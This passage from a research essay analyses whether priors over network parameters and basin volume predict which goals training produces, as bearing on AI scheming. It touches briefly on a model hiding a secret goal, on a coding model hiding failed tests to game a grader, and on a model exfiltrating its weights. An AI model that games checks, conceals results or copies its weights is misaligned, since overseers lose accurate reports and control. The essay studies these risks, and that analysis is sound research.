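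ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is a prior related to the initialization and L is the loss. Training would then have no preference among settings with the same loss beyond what the prior gives them. This is true in principle of Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent with carefully chosen random noise, but only after unrealistically long runs. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that such a sampler lands in each local minimum with a probability proportional to the posterior mass of the bowl around it.

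Scherlis and Belrose think the strong hypothesis is probably false for real networks, and they prove that it fails in a toy case where the loss is a quadratic bowl and the starting weights come from a standard Gaussian. Under gradient descent, the spread of the weights along a direction with curvature h shrinks as e^(−ht). After two units of time, the spread is 0.135 along a direction with curvature 1 and 0.0003 along a direction with curvature 4. The ratio between them is about 400 and keeps growing. In the Bayesian posterior, the ratio is only 2 once there are enough data to outweigh the prior. Training can therefore be much more likely to end near one point than near another with the same loss.

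Adding noise of equal strength in every direction would fix this. But SGD's noise is stronger in steeper directions, and with such noise the distribution generally doesn't settle into the Bayesian one.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore make a weaker claim, the basin volume hypothesis, which compares basins but does not cover where training ends within each one. It holds that the chance of training ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around that region. If the neighbourhood includes every starting point from which gradient descent reaches the region, the hypothesis is nearly a tautology, because the probability of starting at one of those points is the probability of ending in the region. The hypothesis is informative when the neighbourhood includes only points where the loss is already low, which can be a minute part of the whole basin.

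For two low-loss regions A and B, the odds split into two terms:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)]

P is the probability after training, μ₀ is the probability at initialization, and D is the average factor by which training has changed the probability within a region. The strong hypothesis implies that the last term is zero when A and B have equal loss. Scherlis and Belrose also suggest a weaker claim, that the volume term is still larger than the last term at the end of training. For example, if A starts with a million times the probability of B and training favours B by a factor of a thousand, A is still a thousand times more likely than B after training.

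Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note that networks with low training loss can form connected regions in which performance on new data varies a lot. If two networks with different goals lay in the same connected region, the basin version couldn't predict which one training is more likely to reach, because it is about separate basins.

### Counting the functions that training finds

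The most direct support comes from Mingard and colleagues. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined a function by how it labelled 100 test images, which leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from random starts, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Bayesian posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process.

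The two distributions were very similar. On average, the trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong and the Bayesian samples 1.61%. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The two methods' probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while an average function that fits the data has a probability of about 10^−30.

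The agreement held, though often less closely, for other optimizers, for image networks trained on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified 50 film reviews after training on 45,000. An earlier experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar agreement for two variants of SGD on a task with Boolean inputs, but also some possible signs of divergence.

This is good evidence that the architecture and initialization explain much of what training finds on such tasks, but the 913 matching functions are weaker evidence than they seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a function is close to a product of 100 numbers, one for how often networks misclassify each image. If training and Bayesian sampling give similar values for those 100 numbers, they will also give similar probabilities for the functions.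 A test of goals would need to examine how behaviour in different situations varies together, and this experiment had very little such variation to predict.

The Bayesian estimate is also an approximation, based on infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues compared their results with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. The kernel missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. So an idealized version of gradient descent can match SGD less closely than Bayesian sampling does, which suggests that details such as step size matter.

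### Guessing weights at random

A simpler way to test the role of volume, without assuming infinite width, is to draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data. This method, called guess and check, samples from the prior conditioned on a perfect fit, so it shows what volume alone would produce. Chiang and colleagues used it to argue that random networks that fit the data generalize about as well as trained ones.

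Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights in that comparison were too large. They repeated it with LeNet, a small image network, on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks by each method. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With weights this large, the network's outputs are so extreme that the loss is close to zero as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, and SGD practically stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

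Guess and check did not and could not improve with the change in scale. Scaling all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network without biases changes the size of its outputs but not which class scores highest, so the prior over classifiers is the same at every scale. If SGD found functions in proportion to their volume, its accuracy would also be the same at every scale, but changing the scale alone raised it from 84% to 96%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fit the training images perfectly. Further training improved these networks' accuracy on new images in almost all cases.

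Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Widening it helped SGD and left guess and check mostly unchanged, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, which they attribute to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets were tiny. A random labelling matches 32 given labels about once in four billion tries, and each extra image doubles the number of tries needed, so guess and check is impractical for much larger training sets.

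### Does the gap close with more data?

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* studies larger training sets using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for counting states that are too rare to find by sampling. The networks' weights can only be −1 or +1. The algorithm moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours moves towards combinations currently estimated to be rare. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each one is. Some of the runs took more than 600 hours.

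The estimates give the test accuracy a random network would almost certainly have if it fit all the training images. The results below are for a network with about 76,000 weights on MNIST.

| Training images | Random network that fits | Gradient descent on the full set | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of SGD over random sampling fell from 27 percentage points to 7. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* concludes that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume becomes the main factor as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and found that at low training loss, the most common networks often generalized at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. In one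 case, though, the effect disappeared for wide enough networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also found that the most common low-loss networks did very well on the simple task of separating points on spirals.

The trend is less clear than this suggests. Across three architectures and two datasets, every gap shrank between 30 and 300 training images, but between 300 and 600, the gap between random sampling and SGD grew slightly in three of the six cases. Gaps in percentage points can also mislead when both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the random network in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rises for the other two architectures on MNIST, but it falls on pictures of clothing. These results don't establish that the gap would vanish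 with enough data, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

### A case where volume fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can fail completely where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The true table is simple in that it has low rank. In a rank-one table, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row. A 5-by-5 rank-one table has 25 entries but only nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements can be enough to recover it. The network represents the table as a product of weight matrices, possibly with a nonlinear function applied between them.

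As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data and drawing a random network. In the limit, the entries of a random network's table become independent Gaussian numbers, so a network that matches the measurements is no more likely than any other to be right about the rest of the table. The uniform prior over ways of adding 4-digit numbers had the same defect. By contrast, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the table in at least one version of the problem, where the network has two layers and no nonlinearity.

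The proof needs an antisymmetric activation function, such as tanh, for which flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. With such a function and no biases, a wide random network gives unrelated outputs for orthogonal inputs (inputs at right angles to each other). A ReLU network gives correlated outputs for these inputs, and images of digits are far from orthogonal. This may be why the Gaussian process did so well for Mingard and colleagues. It generalizes by treating similar inputs alike, so it does well when similarity to the training data is a good guide, but it can't learn a structure, such as low rank, that similarity doesn't reveal.

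Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that, with no nonlinearity and a true matrix of rank one, guess and check becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so the prior favours solutions that resemble the true matrix. In their experiments, which used 5-by-5 matrices and up to ten layers, gradient descent did well at every depth in the cases the theory covers.

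The theorems apply only above some unspecified width or depth. The result for width also fixes how closely guess and check must fit the data, so it doesn't settle whether a much stricter fit would help. Across the three comparisons, widening the network left random sampling unchanged for Peleg and Hein, improved it in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* and ruined it for Alexander and colleagues. How well volume predicts what training finds seems to depend on the architecture and the task.

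### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Random guessing is hopeless for a large network, but one can start from a trained network and ask how much room there is around it. Scherlis and Belrose define its local volume as the prior probability of the surrounding region in which behaviour stays nearly the same. In most of their experiments, "nearly" means an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats from the trained network's predictions. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

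The basic estimator picks a random direction in parameter space and moves outward from the trained weights until the divergence reaches the threshold. It repeats this for many directions. If r is the distance travelled and n is the number of parameters, the estimated volume is

volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 × average of rⁿ.

This counts only points that one can reach in a straight line without crossing the threshold. Within that region, the estimator is correct on average, but in practice it comes out far too low. Because the exponent is so large, a few rare directions with a large r contribute almost all of the average, and a sample of ordinary size misses them.

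Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 semi-axes, half of length 1 and half of length 10. A random direction mixes all of the axes, and the short ones mostly determine the distance r to the boundary, so r is almost always about 1.4. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 3.2. The volume estimate scales with r to the power of 1,000, so the typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^352. With millions of parameters and a similar range of lengths, the error can reach millions of orders of magnitude.

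Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the region is likely to extend far, then correcting for the bias this introduces. Adam already stores a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which indicates which directions are flat with little extra computation. The chance that an estimate is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so when they compare versions of the estimator, the one that gives the larger number is almost certainly closer to the truth.

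The odds of 1 in 10^360,000,000 for the language model Pythia 31M come from this improved estimator, with the divergence measured on 20 passages of text. These odds amount to about 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million parameters, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. This suggests that either the estimate is still much too low or many of the trained weights have moved to values that were very improbable at the start. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

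Even a perfectly accurate volume estimate would cover only the neighbourhood of one trained network, leaving out any distant parameter settings that compute nearly the same function. It also wouldn't give the probability that training produces the model. That would require measuring how many starting points lead to the model, which Scherlis and Belrose propose as a future test of the volume hypothesis.

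### Networks trained to generalize badly

If volume explains generalization, networks that generalize badly should occupy little volume. Researchers test this by "poisoning" training to produce such networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and added a term to the loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The network still did well on its ordinary training images but did worse on new ones.

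By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than a normal one. This was true even when Scherlis and Belrose measured volume using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. But the poisoned network's volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, and Scherlis and Belrose think the extra term held back learning at first. A larger volume can therefore simply mean that a network has learned less.

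Fan and colleagues got similar results by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. On MNIST, adding just enough of them to equal about 3% of the original data shrank the volume noticeably. On CIFAR-10, there were a few exceptions when only a small number were added.

They also tested the effect of adding correctly labelled examples. They took networks trained on a large dataset and measured how much the parameters could vary while keeping a low loss on a small part of it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks had smaller volumes than networks trained on the small part alone, even though they generalized much better. Any additional demand on a network tends to shrink its volume, although bad labels shrink it more than correct ones. A small volume is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad function, including in the poisoning experiments.

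These results still fit the idea that training favours volume. Training on a small dataset finds a large region that generalizes poorly and misses smaller regions that would generalize well. Adding data removes the large regions that no longer fit. But in two other tasks, separating points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, the networks that training found had smaller volumes than the alternatives from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small regions of the same kind that together take up more volume than any single large one. This could well be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers can't measure the volume of regions they haven't found.

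The choice of optimizer may also affect how strongly training favours volume. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods like Adam partly undo the uneven mapping from parameters to functions by taking larger steps where the function changes slowly. They would then benefit less from the large volume of simple functions, which might explain why they often generalize worse than plain SGD. Mingard and colleagues found that several adaptive optimizers agreed well with Bayesian sampling on their tasks, so any such effect was small there.

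### How far volume predicts outcomes

Volume is most useful for ruling out kinds of functions. If one kind starts with 10^1000 times the probability of another, training would need an equally extreme bias toward the other to reverse the odds. That is probably why trained networks don't memorize digits and then label new ones at random. When the volumes are closer, the optimizer's biases can determine which kind training finds, as they did when smaller starting weights raised SGD's accuracy in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

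In the main experiment of Mingard and colleagues, a function's share of parameter volume usually matched the probability that training found it to within a factor of ten. With agreement that close, a 50-bit difference in volume, Carlsmith's guess for two goals, would have been enough to tell which of two functions training finds more often. But the functions in that experiment differed only in how they labelled 100 images. We don't know how much the agreement worsens for models whose local volume is a number with hundreds of millions of digits.

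Most of the experiments that compared training with random sampling used small networks and narrow tasks. The film-review experiment used 45,000 training examples but only approximated the Bayesian side of the comparison. Peleg and Hein's method of guessing weights at random worked for at most 32 training images. Methods that estimate volumes without guessing can handle more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* reached 600 images with two-valued weights, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues used larger training sets. Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume around a single language model as it trained, but did not check how often training would produce a different function.

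These tests compared labels, table entries or predictions of text, mostly on new data of the same kind as the training data, and none of them measured a goal. To find out whether volume predicts goals, researchers could train many networks on data that fit two goals equally well, count how often each goal results, and compare the counts with the volumes. They would first need a way to tell from a network's behaviour which goal it has.

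## Whether a probability over functions gives a probability over goals

Each parameter setting determines exactly one function, so a prior over parameters gives every function a definite probability. But the same function can fit several goals. For example, we can describe a network that collects coins as wanting coins, wanting reward, or wanting something that coins will help it get later. Networks that behave quite differently can also all count as wanting coins. A probability over functions therefore gives a probability over goals only if we add a rule for assigning goals to functions.

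### Eight settings and four functions

Suppose a network has eight equally likely parameter settings. Four compute f₁, two compute f₂, one computes f₃, and one computes f₄. If only f₁ counts as pursuing goal G, then G has probability 1/2 when we count settings and 1/4 when we count functions.

Now suppose f₃ acts like f₁ apart from an occasional mistake, and we decide that this is close enough.

| Functions that count as pursuing G | Probability of G, counting settings | Probability of G, counting functions |
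|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| f₁ and f₃ | 5/8 | 1/2 |

The probability has risen by a quarter in one column and doubled in the other, although nothing about the network has changed.

Some functions also fit more than one goal. If a second goal H fits f₁ and f₂, then by settings G fits with probability 1/2 and H with probability 3/4, which add up to more than 1. To get a distribution over goals, we have to divide each function's probability among the goals it fits:

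P(G) = Σ P(G | f) · P(f), summed over all functions f.

With the original rule for G, splitting the probability of f₁ equally between the two goals gives G a probability of 1/4, H a probability of 1/2, and networks with neither goal the remaining 1/4. The prior over parameters determines P(f) but not P(G | f).

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning describes goals precisely with a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step from a state s, through an action a, to a new state s′. A policy chooses an action in each state, and it is optimal if it has the highest expected total reward. In this total, each reward is multiplied by a factor γ < 1 for every step of delay.

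If a goal is a reward function, we could say that a network has every goal for which its policy is optimal. But there are always infinitely many of these. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can also add a "shaping" term:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

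The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so over a whole run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This shifts every policy's total from s₀ equally, so the policies' ranking stays the same. A robot rewarded only for reaching its charger can therefore have the same optimal behaviour as one also rewarded for progress along the way, though people might well describe their goals differently. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

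In a single known environment, many more rewards are equivalent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An optimal policy reveals which actions are best in each state but not by how much, so the rewards for worse actions can take any values that keep those actions worse. If telling the truth earns 1, lying could earn 0.9 or −1,000. An agent that makes random errors reveals more, because it makes an error less often when the error loses more reward, but we can use this only if we know how its errors depend on the reward lost.

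The ambiguity gets worse when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit everything an agent does in one environment and still give arbitrary values, in a second environment, to actions whose outcomes have different probabilities there. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to. Arguments about scheming concern this sort of change, from training to deployment, so we may learn nothing about deployment from a reward inferred from training behaviour.

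A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. If pursuing a goal just means acting optimally for it, then every network pursues this goal, so it has probability 1 under any prior over functions. Yet a uniform prior over reward values gives it probability 0.

A uniform prior over rewards also depends on how we describe them. Suppose an agent can go through a left door to a single prize or a right door to a room where it picks one of three prizes. If the four prizes have independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1, each prize is equally likely to be the best, so 75% of reward functions favour the right door. We could instead describe the same rewards by the value of the best prize behind each door and by how far the other two prizes on the right fall short of the best one there. If the two best values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, 50% of reward functions favour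 the right door.

### A goal and its mirror image

So far, we have assumed that the agent pursues its goal perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any policy. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

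Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude such cases. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that are almost as simple as any explanation of π can be:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
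- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1.

Any pair that fits π contains enough information to reconstruct π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of these three pairs. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits. The pair people would consider reasonable, with particular values and biases, is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable".

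Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged. Someone who plays chess well to win makes the same moves as someone who wants to lose and always picks the move that serves that goal worst. If reversing both signs takes five extra bits of code, a prior that halves the probability for each bit can favour one description over the other by a factor of at most 32. However, one could design a programming language in which the reasonable pair of planner and reward is the shortest.

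This result is less of a problem for forecasting behaviour than for identifying goals, since all the pairs describe the same policy. But the pairs give different predictions about what the agent would do if it planned better, which is what people want to know when they extrapolate from today's models to more capable ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or as a plausible goal, which we can't infer from behaviour alone. A simplicity prior over functions therefore doesn't give a simplicity prior over goals without such an assumption.

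### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

Belrose and Pope distinguish two views of what a goal is. According to goal realism, a network has an internal objective that explains its behaviour. According to goal reductionism, the network has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and talk of goals is a way of summarizing them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives several arguments for goal reductionism.

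Realists often imagine a "goal slot", whose contents someone could replace while the rest of the system went on working just as well for the new goal. Such a system is inefficient because it has to store information useful only for other goals, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for its own task. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable parts.

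Another argument is that an internal objective need not describe what the system does. In one example, a hospital planning system uses a language model to propose N plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest chance. When N is very large, Belrose and Pope expect the system to pick plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but not plans to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. This is a good argument against assuming that a strong search must produce a schemer. But the internal objective still has a large effect, because a hospital that never operates is a bad result that nobody would predict from the language model alone.

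Belrose and Pope's third argument concerns the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that natural selection can't produce frogs that aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because in a frog's habitat snapping at either catches just as many flies. Fodor treated this as a problfor Darwinism. Belrose and Pope think his mistake is to assume that the frog has one precise target, when selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the frog is likely to meet. That seems correct, but whatever we call the frog's goal, it may still snap at a pellet in a laboratory. Reductionism removes the question of what the frog really wants, but Belrose and Pope accept that what it will do somewhere new is still an open question.

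Critics in the comments made two good replies. Organisms have distinct organs even though evolution doesn't build them from separately trained parts, so training a network as a whole doesn't show that it will lack distinct parts. Someone who thinks that goals must reduce to something simpler could also reduce them to internal mechanisms instead of behaviour. Belrose answered that common training algorithms directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. But they do this by changing weights, and those changes could build an internal mechanism that selects actions. One critic argued that general-purpose search is a compact way to solve many problems, so a bias towards simplicity should favour it, but doubted that this holds for current architectures.

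Greenblatt gives a more specific defence of counting goals, arguing that a network predicts many long-run outcomes but needs only one near-perfect correlate of reward. If the network's goal were a random linear combination of its internal signals, long-run outcomes would almost certainly make up most of it.

The answer again depends on the coordinates. Suppose a network combines 99 independent long-run signals and one reward signal, all of the same size, with each signal's weight drawn from a standard Gaussian. The reward signal almost never accounts for more than 90% of the variation in the result. If the network stores the reward signal at 100 times the size of the others, the reward signal passes that threshold about three times in four. The argument therefore needs evidence about how real networks scale their signals, and a reason to think that training selects among them in a way that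 resembles these random draws.

### What each view allows

If a network does have a goal slot, a prior over its contents can make sense. Huemer's restriction of indifference to explanatory variables would favour counting goals in this case. In Byrnes's example, a program that sets its goal to whatever random bits are in memory is shorter than one that specifies a particular goal, and nearly all the goals the shorter program could end up with are unintended. But the prior depends on how the slot encodes goals and on whether training leaves its contents random.

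Realism also means that a prior over functions isn't enough to give a probability over goals. In the eight-setting network, suppose that three of the four settings for f₁ contain an internal objective G and the fourth reproduces the same behaviour from memory. If no other setting contains G and all eight settings are equally likely, the probability of G is 3/8. With a uniform prior over functions, the probability of G depends on how we divide f₁'s probability among its four settings. Dividing it equally would give 3/16.

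A reductionist can use any prior over functions, including one induced by the initialization distribution, but has no separate prior over goals. The probability that a model has goal G is the total probability of the functions we agree to describe as having G. The claim that "there are more possible goals that lead to scheming" doesn't by itself support expecting scheming, because listing more goals doesn't add any functions.

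Belrose and Pope's case seems strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a goal slot. It doesn't rule out goal slots in future systems, because their efficiency argument is about what training tends to produce, and developers could also build in a separate objective on purpose.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Attempts to measure goal-directedness could provide the missing rule. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a policy by how well they can predict its actions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. For each level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the original policy's actions and compare its predictions with uniform guessing.

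In their example, a mouse smells cheese on the left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, and guessing has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score does not depend on the sign of the utility function. This is the same ambiguity between a goal and its opposite, but here it can be removed by giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

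This measure lets us compute a volume for a goal, at least for the mouse. Let p be the probability that the mouse moves towards the cheese, the same on both sides. We say the mouse pursues cheese if p is above chance and its score reaches some threshold.

| Threshold | Probability of pursuing cheese, p uniform | Probability of pursuing cheese, log-odds of p uniform from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (p at least 80%) | 20% | 43% |
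| 0.37 (p at least 90%) | 10% | 39% |

The measure turns a prior over behaviour into a probability for a goal, but we still have to choose the prior and the threshold.

We also have to choose which variables the goal could be about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to take exactly the actions it takes. In another of their experiments, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a target region. As they enlarged the region, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as an agent that wanted only those squares would. A rule that picks the best-fitting goal would therefore have assigned the agent a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

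The calculation requires running different policies in the environment and may well be intractable for a large model. The score also covers only situations the policy encounters. If a schemer and an honest model act alike on training inputs, they get the same score on those inputs for every utility function.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal, using subtasks to estimate what each model can do. Most of the models didn't fully apply their abilities, especially when gathering information. This method separates effort from skill, but someone has to specify the goal first, so it doesn't reveal which goal a model has.

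In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in a grid. One version of the grid also contained a key that had no use. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. One could describe this as a single goal of reaching the square, with the key as a distraction, or as two goals, with a weaker one of getting keys.

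Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. This is the most useful kind of evidence for separating a planner from its goal, because it limits what the planner could have known. But changing the internal activity at a single layer didn't reliably change the model's moves, so they don't claim that the decoded map causes the behaviour.

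Others doubt there is an objective fact to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system has goals depends on choices made beforehand, including where to draw its boundary and which goals count as meaningful. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) adds that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

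Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers couldn't predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. They take this as a sign that networks don't directly encode goals. This is weak evidence, because they tried only a few kinds of classifier and could probably have told the networks apart by running them on examples from both tasks. The argument about levels of detail is stronger, because a count of goals changes whenever someone splits one goal into several.

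For many safety questions, we can avoid the problem by asking about an action instead of a goal. The statement "the model copies its weights to an outside server when it has the chance" describes a set of functions once we specify the situations and what counts as copying. Any prior over functions that covers those situations gives this set a probability, so we don't need to decide what goal the model has. The prior still has to represent accurately how behaviour in training carries over to situations outside training.

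## Which prior applies when training starts from a pretrained model

Developers build today's language models in stages. Pretraining adjusts random weights until the network predicts the next word well across a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards some of the model's outputs. These later stages turn the text predictor into an assistant and give it whatever goals an assistant has. Because they start from the pretrained weights, which random initialization would almost never produce, a prior for these stages should be centred on those weights.

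*Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) constructs such a prior for image networks. The method trains a pretrained network a little further and records how its weights move, which gives a mean w̄ and a covariance matrix Σ. The prior for a new task is a Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance λΣ. The factor λ widens the prior because the best weights for the old task may not be the best for the new one. Setting λ too small hurt accuracy much more than setting it too large. A Gaussian with the same mean but equal variance in every direction did consistently worse, so pretraining provides information about which directions the weights can safely move in, as well as a starting point.

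For a language model, the pretrained prior reflects human writing. Some critics of counting arguments emphasize this because those arguments usually assume a mathematically convenient prior instead, such as one that favours short programs. They give the example of a self-driving taxi trained on passenger ratings. There are probably far more ways to earn good ratings by breaking traffic laws or cheating the rating system than by driving properly. If the outcome depended only on these counts, training would produce bad taxis. But engineers can first build a safe car and then adjust it, within limits, to please passengers.

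Defenders of the counting argument reply that this only shows we don't know what the prior is like, and that not knowing is no reason to think it benign. That seems right, and human writing includes many villains. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is standard in stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that training after pretraining encouraged it.

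### Reweighting by reward

In reinforcement learning, we can write down exactly how the pretrained model acts as a prior. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model produces the output x, and let r(x) be the reward for x. Developers often penalize the new model π for moving away from the old one, so training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible π is

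π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write out the divergence and combine the two terms:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β))] = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π\*. The result has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for everything an agent does over a series of steps.

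Suppose a coding model can either report a failed test or hide it. The pretrained model reports it 99% of the time. The grader sometimes doesn't detect a hidden failure, so hiding it earns an average reward of 1.2, compared with 1 for reporting it.

| β | Factor by which the odds of hiding rise | Probability of hiding | Probability of hiding if rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 1% |
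| 0.05 | 55 | 36% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 1% |

An extra reward of β ln 2 doubles the odds, so it offsets one bit of prior improbability. When the rewards are equal, the odds are the same as they were after pretraining, whatever β is.

This formula doesn't depend on how we parameterize the weights. It contains only the probabilities of outputs and their rewards, and describing a weight by its cube root changes neither. It also doesn't need a uniform distribution over outputs, because the pretrained model supplies the probabilities.

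This account describes an ideal result that training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain some regularities in real training, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the pretrained model. Without a penalty on that divergence, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and the prior matters only when outputs tie. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a set level. So a model can stay close to its prior because training is short.

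### Prompts that training never uses

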